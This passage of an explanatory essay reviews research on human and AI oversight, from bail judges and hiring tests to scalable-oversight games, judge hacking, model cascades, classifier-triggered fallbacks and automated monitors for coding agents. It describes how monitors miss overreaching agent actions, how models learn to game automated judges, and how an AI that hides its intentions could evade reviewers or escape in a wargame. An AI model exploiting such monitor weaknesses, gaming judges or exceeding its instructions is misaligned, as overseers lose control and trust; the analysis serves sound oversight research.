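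The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it had wrong, which was not a significant gain. The suggestions mainly brought people up to the AI's level. Xu and colleagues blame overreliance for the smaller gain. Participants often used a suggestion as a shortcut, and they tended to stick with the first one even when the second was right.

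Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show that a person who weighs an AI's answer carefully can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a positive blood test is six times as likely in a patient who has it. A positive result raises the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. An AI that has read the same test also reports 40%. A doctor who treats the AI's report as new evidence multiplies the odds by six again and arrives at 80%. She may then start a treatment that neither she nor the AI would have chosen alone.

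In their model, the AI's effect depends on how much of its information the person already has. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a better one makes the pair better than either alone, and a very good one should decide by itself. The person makes the same mistake however good the AI is, but the mistake does more harm as the AI improves.

### Choosing between two AI answers

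People were far more useful in a quiz tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran for *AI, Take the Wheel*. Nine teams of experienced players each worked with two AI systems. In one part of the game, the team agreed on its own answer, saw both AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time according to the paper's results table, though its text gives slightly more than a third. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always choosing a correct AI answer when there was one.

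Most of the improvement came from choosing between the AIs' answers, though the players also supplied answers of their own. In about half of the cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in it, and it adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of those cases. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers. Recognising a right answer takes less knowledge than producing one. For example, one question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI proposed carbon with 93% confidence and the other nitrogen with 87%. Anyone with a periodic table can check this by counting. The team had already said nitrogen and kept it. The participants in the lie-detection study had a single verdict and no comparable way to check it.

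Other conditions were favourable too. The players were experts, the organisers wrote questions on which people and AI have different strengths, and the players could see how well each AI was doing. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Teams did worst when one AI repeated their own wrong answer. They then failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time, perhaps because they took the agreement as independent confirmation.

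In another part of the game, the AIs could answer without asking the team, and a wrong answer could lose points. A team could respond only by muting an AI for the rest of the game. One team muted an AI after it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question about Christ. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have with their AIs left on. But most muting came later than it should have, after the AI had already lost points. Teams had to judge each AI as a whole from its record, so they could act only after it had answered some questions.

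### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A scoring tool predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. A bad override could put someone in jail or lead to a crime. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, rejecting 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Like the participants in the lie-detection study, they were more likely to reject the algorithm's output when it was harsher.

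These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, a fair comparison would have the tool release the 80% with the lowest risk scores, but the judge detained some of those people. Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes from other judges' cases. The court assigned cases almost at random among the judges on a given shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. When a judge released nearly everyone with a low score, those defendants' behavior therefore shows how the low-scoring group behaves as a whole. Where no judge released the entire group, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

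The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Otherwise, a judge who released more people only because she set a different threshold would look like a poor predictor.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 83% of defendants were released before trial, so this amounts to about 20 extra cases of misconduct per 1,000 defendants. Judges made about 180 overrides per 1,000 defendants, which suggests one extra case for every nine overrides. This ratio is rough, because some overrides only reflected a judge's preference for a different release rate.

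About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding at random. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Neither override frequency nor years of experience distinguished the good fallbacks from the bad ones in this study.

The better and weaker judges did differ in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They then detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

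Even with more than three years of cases, the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise for a court to identify the best 10% and let only them override the tool. An organisation that reviews its fallback's decisions for a few months will usually know less about how good its fallback is.

How often judges override also depends on who gets the blame. In a natural experiment studied by Albright, bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, apparently because judges who followed them had less to fear from a mistake. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the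 judges were overriding less without predicting noticeably better.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Testing lengthened the average stay in the job by about 15%, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

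Hoffman and colleagues measured overrides by counting an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red one over somebody with a better rating. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

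Carrier Management (2015) reports that green applicants who were passed over for a yellow one, but whom the firm hired later, stayed about 8% longer than the yellow applicant. The typical job lasted about three months, so such an exception shortened employment by roughly a week. At the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that exceptions brought in more productive people, which could have justified the shorter stays.

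This design is weaker than the one for judges because nobody assigned managers to applicants at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after all the green ones turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The researchers tried to limit both problems by comparing managers with similar pools of applicants.

### Doctors, false alarms and lost practice

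The evidence on doctors is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in which Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions made radiologists more likely to decide correctly, on average, only if the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

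With medication alerts, by contrast, the doctor proposes a prescription, software acts as the monitor, and the doctor may dismiss its warning. If 5 of 100 alerts concern a real danger, a doctor who judges every alert correctly dismisses 95 of them, so a high dismissal rate doesn't necessarily mean that doctors are careless.

But a doctor may be a much worse fallback when she has to sort through so many false alarms. Suppose she needs a minute to check an alert properly and has 25 minutes. She can check a quarter of the 100 alerts, and will catch one or two of the five dangers if she picks at random. If the hospital removes 60 false alerts, she can check 25 of the remaining 40 and will catch about three. She could instead spend 15 seconds on each of the 100 alerts, but then she might miss the details that distinguish a real danger. People who see mostly false alarms may also start dismissing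 alerts out of habit, known as alert fatigue. A programmer who must approve every command from a coding agent can fall into the same habit.

A person who rarely needs to act also gets little practice. Suppose a reviewer errs in 8% of cases and the system in 10%, with equal stakes either way. By the break-even rule from the off-switch game, deferring to the reviewer helps slightly. If the reviewer's error rate rises to 12% after a year of approving the system's answers, deferring becomes harmful. The log might not show this decline, because a reviewer who approves almost everything leaves little record of their own judgement.

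The experiments on human-AI teams can't show how large this effect is. Vaccaro and colleagues note in their 2026 analysis that the results don't establish how working with AI affects people's skills over time. The quiz tournament's design could help measure this, because teams had to commit to an answer before they saw the AIs' answers. A hospital could similarly ask doctors for unaided decisions on a sample of cases, which would keep them in practice and show whether they were still better than the system at anything.

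### Deciding what people should review

If people can review only some of a system's work, the operator has to choose what they see. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, solve a version of this problem for firms that estimate averages, such as customers' answers to survey questions, from cheap AI predictions and a limited number of human answers. The best number of human answers for each question is proportional to

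√(wA/c)

where *w* is the question's importance, *c* the cost of an answer and *A* the variation in people's answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. In a real survey of 68 questions, *A* ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If all questions are equally important and cost the same, the hardest should therefore get about three times as many human answers as the easiest.

The firm doesn't know *A* in advance, so the method estimates it while spending the budget. The method reached the same accuracy as an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers in simulations, but only 4.5% fewer in the real survey. An equal split wastes little when tasks are fairly similar, and the savings were larger in scenarios where importance, cost and difficulty varied together.

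Reviewing an individual decision helps only if the reviewer can correct the AI's mistake, whereas adding another human answer improves an average. Suppose an AI is wrong on 40% of one kind of case, and reviewers can correct 10% of those errors. On another kind, it is wrong on 10% of cases, and reviewers can correct 80% of the errors. If reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one, 100 reviews fix four errors in cases of the first kind and eight in cases of the second. Reviewers should therefore spend their time on the second kind, even though the AI is much more reliable there.

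A rule based only on the AI's confidence would lead to the opposite choice. The study by Xu and colleagues suggests that routing cases by type would be better. In one set of deception questions, people caught the kind of manipulation con artists use, while the AI caught technical threats. An operator who knew this could route cases accordingly, without needing the AI to recognise its own mistakes.

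### Prescription renewals in Utah

Operators can also reduce review as a system builds up a record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes an agreement under which Doctronic's AI system renews routine prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them.

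Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must check the first 250 prescription renewals in each drug class before the system may act alone in that class. After that, physicians review a random sample of about 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes slightly different stages, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

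During real-time review, the physician is a fallback who can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. A physician who reviews renewals later can find a pattern of errors, which can lead the state to tighten the rules again, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

The stages also provide less reassurance than they might appear to. If physicians find no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 clean reviews, the limit falls to 0.24%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the limits roughly double. Less careful physicians therefore report fewer errors, but their clean reviews are weaker evidence that the error rate is low. The 10% sample is also slow to reveal a change. If a software update raised the error rate to 1%, the sample from the next 1,000 renewals would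 contain one error on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

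## Language models checked or replaced by weaker models

People who oversee a language model often have nothing to compare its work with, whereas a physician who reviews one of Doctronic's renewals can compare it with the patient's existing prescription. The model writes text or code, and may run commands, and engineers can rarely name a state in which the result is sure to be safe. They also can't simulate what a reader will do with an answer the way they can simulate a braking car. The monitor therefore has to judge the proposal itself, often with little other evidence.

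Refusing to answer is the closest equivalent to stopping the car. It keeps a harmful answer from reaching anyone, but it doesn't help the user and cannot undo earlier answers. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run code with little supervision, have something closer to a recoverable set. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code may edit files inside a project without a check because version control lets users review the edits afterwards. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that 9,280 of 10,000 actions in one snapshot of OpenAI's internal use stayed inside the sandbox. Engineers who make more of an agent's actions harmless or reversible can let it act more often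 without improving the monitor.

Someone or something has to judge the other 720 actions and most answers in ordinary conversation. An older or smaller model that people trust more is usually weaker than the model it judges.

### Judging across a gap in ability

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) studies a version of this problem: whether training on a weak model's labels can bring out a stronger model's abilities. In 2024, Guo and colleagues extended the idea to vision models, and Lang and colleagues analysed it mathematically. In this research the weak model is a teacher, and the stronger model may learn to do better than the labels. A monitor's mistakes have a more direct effect, because a command it wrongly approves will run.

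Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If an overseer has a rating of E_G in some game and its opponent has a rating of E_H, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. A 200-point deficit reduces it to 24%, and a 400-point deficit to 9%.

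Each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as an attacker, based on games between every pair of models. Engels and colleagues compare these with the model's general rating, which comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat while models are too weak to play, rise with general ability, then level off once models play perfectly. Ratings followed this pattern in a simple counting game, where players take turns adding between one and four to a total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The ratings stopped rising once models could play the winning strategy.

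The main experiments used four games that resemble oversight more closely:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one hidden Mafia member | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

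The gap in the table is a difference in general ratings, and the difference in a particular game can be larger or smaller. Success generally falls further as the gap widens, but a judge in a debate can always get about 50% by guessing, so the 51.7% for Debate is hardly better than chance.

Oversight can also be done in several steps. A trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. Every step must succeed, but each gap is smaller. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and an attacker is 400 points worse than an overseer of the same general ability. If the target is 600 points more capable than the first overseer, a single step succeeds 24% of the time. With three steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and all three succeed 44% of the time. The calculation assumes that one successful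 round makes a model trustworthy enough to oversee the next. This assumption fails if the model behaved well only to pass.

A better overseer helped much more in some games than in others. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved with general ability while attackers hardly did. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved steeply and auditors only slightly. The stronger attackers more often wrote a change that worked, meaning that the program still passed its normal tests but failed on one chosen input. They were no better at hiding their changes.

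These estimates are rough. Even the strongest attackers in Backdoor Code barely won more than half of their games against the weakest auditors, so the 10.0% seems to come from extrapolating the fitted lines beyond the games that Engels and colleagues ran. The attackers had also been told to attack, and in Wargames a third model decided whether the escape had succeeded. A 400-point gap is therefore not a reliable threshold for danger in a real system. The games are better evidence that the same gap can matter a lot in one task and little in another.

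### How weak judges go wrong

Weak judges sometimes miss basic mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studies models that learn during training to satisfy an automated judge. In one example, the correct answer to a puzzle about the populations of three towns was 12,000. A model with only half a billion parameters calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, failed to double a number, got a town's name wrong and answered 1,550. The judge accepted this answer, perhaps because it was short and had the expected format. A judge can therefore fail even without a large gap in ability between it and the model, if the model learns what a good answer looks like faster than it learns to produce one.

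Other judges notice faults but are too lenient about them. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns the psychological safety of chatbots, attributes most of the difference between openly available judges and leading ones to leniency. Suppose scores from 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale count as failures. A judge that adds three points to every score will report no failures, even if it ranks every answer correctly. Developers can correct this by further training or, in so simple a case, by moving the threshold, so a monitor that misses every failure doesn't necessarily have to be replaced by a more capable model. Leading models were also too lenient, but less so. In one case, Claude named the safety failure in its reasoning but did not reflect it in its score.

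An average score can also hide the faults an operator cares about. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests judges under eight conditions. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 89.7%, and was best under five conditions, but another judge was better at noticing that an answer had left something out. The judges differed most in sensitivity to factual errors, by 79.9 percentage points, and almost as much in how well they resisted the influence of an answer's length or position. An operator who wants a monitor to catch omissions should therefore test it on omissions.

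How a judge gives its verdict may matter more than which of several good judges is used. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the best models of one half-year judged the models of the next. Switching among the three strongest judges typically changed the squared error of the resulting predictions by 0.30, while switching between comparing two answers and scoring each separately typically changed it by 0.78. However, the three judges were probably close in ability, so these results are little evidence about a much weaker judge. The task also tolerated mistakes, because errors on individual answers can cancel out in an estimate of a model's overall ability. In contrast, a monitor's other decisions can't make up for approving the wrong command.

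Weak overseers can still be useful in groups. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that groups of weaker overseers kept a stronger agent's violation rate close to a chosen target of 10% in two test environments.

### What a weaker model loses when it does the work

If a monitor rejects an answer, a weaker model may have to write a new one. The best evidence on how much worse the new answer will be comes from cascades, which engineers build mainly to save money. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes the tasks on which it has low confidence to a more capable and expensive model. The deferral rate is the share of tasks it passes on.

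If the cheap model costs c₁ per task, the expensive one costs c₂, and the deferral rate is *d*, the average cost is

c₁ + d × c₂.

In an example from *Conformal Cascade* (2026), the cheap model costs 1 per task and the expensive model costs 2.7. If the cheap model defers 20% of tasks to the expensive one, the average cost per task is 1.54, 43% less than always using the expensive model. At 50% the saving is only 13%. Above 63% the cascade costs more than the expensive model alone, because most tasks use both models.

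Large savings are possible with little loss of accuracy. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) cites work by Jung and colleagues that reduced use of the strongest model by up to 82.5% while keeping the error rate below a set limit with high probability. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compares cascades from three developers on educational scoring. The table shows the savings compared with always using the large model, and the change in kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

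| Models | Cost saved | Median delay saved | Change in kappa (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 76% | 61% | −0.017 (−0.039 to +0.005) |
| GPT | 49% | 64% | −0.007 (−0.020 to +0.005) |
| Gemini | 81% | 82% | −0.026 (−0.042 to −0.010) |

Only the Gemini cascade was clearly worse than its large model. The small Gemini model's confidence poorly predicted whether it was right, so it kept tasks that it should have passed to the large model. A weak model can therefore replace a strong one on many tasks with little loss in performance, provided its confidence is a good predictor of whether it is right.

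A safety override usually lacks this advantage, because the weak model doesn't choose which tasks to take. Suppose there are 700 easy tasks and 300 hard ones. The strong model gets 97% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones right, and the weak model gets 95% and 50%. The strong model alone gets 919 tasks right. If a cascade gives the weak model the easy tasks, the total falls by 14, to 905. If a monitor instead flags the hard tasks and gives those to the weak model, the total falls by 90, to 829. The loss is more than six times as large with the monitor, even though the weak model does less than half as many tasks. If dangerous requests also tend to be difficult, figures from cascades are therefore likely to understate the loss from an override.

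As in learning to defer, the two models' average accuracies are not enough to predict the loss. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests cascades in which the strongest model judges whether a text contains unsupported statements and passes its least confident cases to weaker models. For three types of unsupported statement, accuracy peaked at between 82.2% and 84.6% when the strongest model passed on 20 to 30% of cases, and eventually fell with more deferral. For a fourth type, every deferral rate tested made the result worse. The weaker models were evidently better than the strongest one on only some of its uncertain cases.

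*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found a limit in the other direction, where a classifier that uses very little compute passes uncertain cases to a large language model. Beyond a certain deferral rate, sending more cases to the large model increased the error rate, although the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

The general rule is that the error rate of a cascade equals the first model's error rate minus

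d × (first model's error rate on deferred tasks − second model's error rate on the same tasks).

In the example with 1,000 tasks, the weak model alone errs on 18.5%. It passes 30% of the tasks to the strong model. On those tasks, the weak model would err half the time and the strong model errs 20% of the time, so the cascade errs on 9.5% of all tasks. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses a similar formula to study why some pairs of models work well together. In most of the paper's scenarios, including some that priced each error at $10,000, a cascade from Llama 3.1 405B to Qwen3 235B gave a better balance of accuracy, cost and delay than Qwen3 alone.

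A cascade should also beat the best single model available at the same cost. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) makes this comparison. The same model was cheapest on all five of its datasets, but the most accurate model varied, so which model is stronger can depend on the task.

*From Deferral to Learning* proposes improving the weak model by giving it strategies from the strong one. This makes sense when the only aim is to save money. But when the weak model is a trusted fallback used for safety, it would be learning from the untrusted model and might repeat that model's faults.

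Some researchers have also proposed that a trusted weaker model edit a stronger model's suspect output instead of replacing it.

### Requests sent to a less capable model

Companies now replace strong models with weaker ones in products. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model to that point. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests on some topics. The main worry was that users might get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. As with the patient using the morphine pump, nobody can verify the user. The monitors are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results.

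These fallbacks are safe partly because they lack some dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the current fallback for biology, Claude Opus 5, as less able than Fable 5 to help a malicious user. A language model that got much better at virology would become less suitable as a fallback for virology questions, whereas a car's fallback gets safer as its brakes get stronger. The ideal fallback would be excellent at harmless biology and useless for making weapons, but the two require much of the same knowledge.

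Anthropic uses different fallbacks for different topics. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers, which also send requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is thus a trusted fallback for biology but an untrusted model for cybersecurity.

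At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that covers both people who never ask about biology and people who ask about it most of the time. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at first, knowing that many were harmless. It estimates that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The fallback let people use Fable 5 for other work in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

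Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new cybersecurity classifier, added in June, flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. In August, a new biology classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, with no improvement in the fallback model. Fallbacks fell partly because the classifier was better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, and partly because Anthropic allowed questions it had previously blocked as a precaution. The announcement says that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but doesn't give the miss rates needed to tell whether the change reduced safety.

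More capable models can also need monitoring on more topics. Opus 5 has no special fallback for biology, but its successor, Opus 5.5, does, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* attributes to the newer model's greater abilities. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though its cybersecurity safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2, the newest version, released in November, as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos, so Anthropic in effect applies a less restrictive switching rule to users it has checked.

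By default, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation after one flagged request, unless the user switches back. A flag on the tenth of 40 requests may therefore leave the weaker model to answer 31 of them. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is still part of the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

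A false alarm can also cost users money. Anthropic charges for the weaker model's answer at that model's rates. For biology, it also charges for refusals that arrive before any output, and says this discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A biologist with a harmless question may pay for both a refusal and a weaker answer. Such refusals are free for cybersecurity, because Anthropic charges for them only in the categories where it says false alarms are rarest.

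The loudest complaints were about a restriction that affected very little traffic. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on some requests about developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected roughly 30% or more of their requests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers accused the company of secret sabotage.

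Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. It explained, in a passage Willison also quotes, that people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so these must be more robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. But users who don't know that a system has limited its answer can't ask another model or correct for the loss, and a researcher might conclude that a good idea had failed. A visible fallback may interrupt more people, but they can tell which model answered.

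OpenAI has also changed its approach. Under an earlier system described in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. After repeated flags, Codex could send all of a user's requests there. Vaughan counts dozens of reports of false alarms. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a user complains of a warning during ordinary software development that did not identify the offending prompt. Such complaints show that false alarms happen, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because satisfied users rarely write in.

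For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead runs an additional check, which delays the answer. The user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but Codex does not switch models without telling the user. The user can therefore consider how difficult the task is when deciding whether to wait or accept a weaker answer. After many risky requests, the extra checks may temporarily apply to all of the user's requests. For its newer cybersecurity models, including GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity. It expects this to affect a small portion of traffic and acknowledges that it may flag legitimate defensive work.

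### Checking a coding agent's commands

Coding agents used to ask their users before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Most of the commands are probably safe, but users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently examine some requests more closely than others.

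Anthropic tested whether people would reject dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only six that the monitor had missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

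The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so a careful engineer would probably do better. Anthropic itself recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to working systems. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers would have rejected.

Since August, this monitor has been the default for many Claude Code users. As Anthropic's engineers described it earlier, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than the company's best. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has flagged. The engineers measured both on real commands from Anthropic's staff and on 52 real cases in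 which the agent had gone beyond its instructions:

| | Harmless commands blocked | Overreaching commands missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but more than doubles the misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A more capable monitor might interpret such instructions better, but it would still lack any information the user had left out.

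OpenAI's equivalent uses GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It would have blocked 0.9% of a sample of actions that users had approved. In tests with artificial examples, it caught 90.3% of the agent's overreaching actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful reviewers are better at both detecting risk and working out what the user wants. A better monitor can thus reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas changing the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

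After a block, the same untrusted agent usually keeps the task instead of handing it to a weaker model. It receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions it checked. The agent found another way in four cases and asked the user in the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted the user. Because the strong model keeps doing the work, a false alarm often leads to only one more attempt, and the monitor's competence matters much more than how well any replacement can program.

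Claude Code's last fallback is the user. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. This sends the most disputed actions to users, who missed most dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Users might take these approval prompts more seriously because they now see few of them, but the experiment did not test prompts that follow a series of blocks.

Fewer prompts save a lot of time. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic, which bills by the token (a unit of text), says the monitor uses few extra tokens, and it no longer charges subscribers for them. Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the monitor is useful. This evidence is weak because, if the monitor blocks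 0.4% of harmless commands, a session of 26 harmless commands has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated monitor. The monitor may not account for the whole difference, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

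Users can also remove much of the protection. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The automated mode ignores such rules. Codex's reviewer judges only requests to act outside the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that broad rules often remove the boundary the reviewer is supposed to guard. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer is not a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

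### Changing only the fallback

Few of these studies vary only the fallback's ability. Engels and colleagues varied the overseer, but their overseers only judged and never had to do the other model's work. In cascades, the weak model usually both answers and decides what to pass on. Replacing it with a better model changes both abilities at once, and the small Gemini model's poor judgement of its own answers shows how much the ability to decide what to pass on can matter. The studies of coding agents compare monitors, and the same agent continues after a block.

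Anthropic sent flagged biology requests for Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 at launch and now sends them to Opus 5. But the classifier changed during the same summer, so Opus 5 receives different requests from those Opus 4.8 received in June. A fair comparison would keep the classifier fixed and have Fable 5 and both fallbacks answer the same flagged requests, all confirmed by reviewers to be harmless. The difference in quality between Fable 5's answers and a fallback's would be the quality lost to false alarms, and the difference between the two fallbacks would be the part of that loss that a better fallback recovers.
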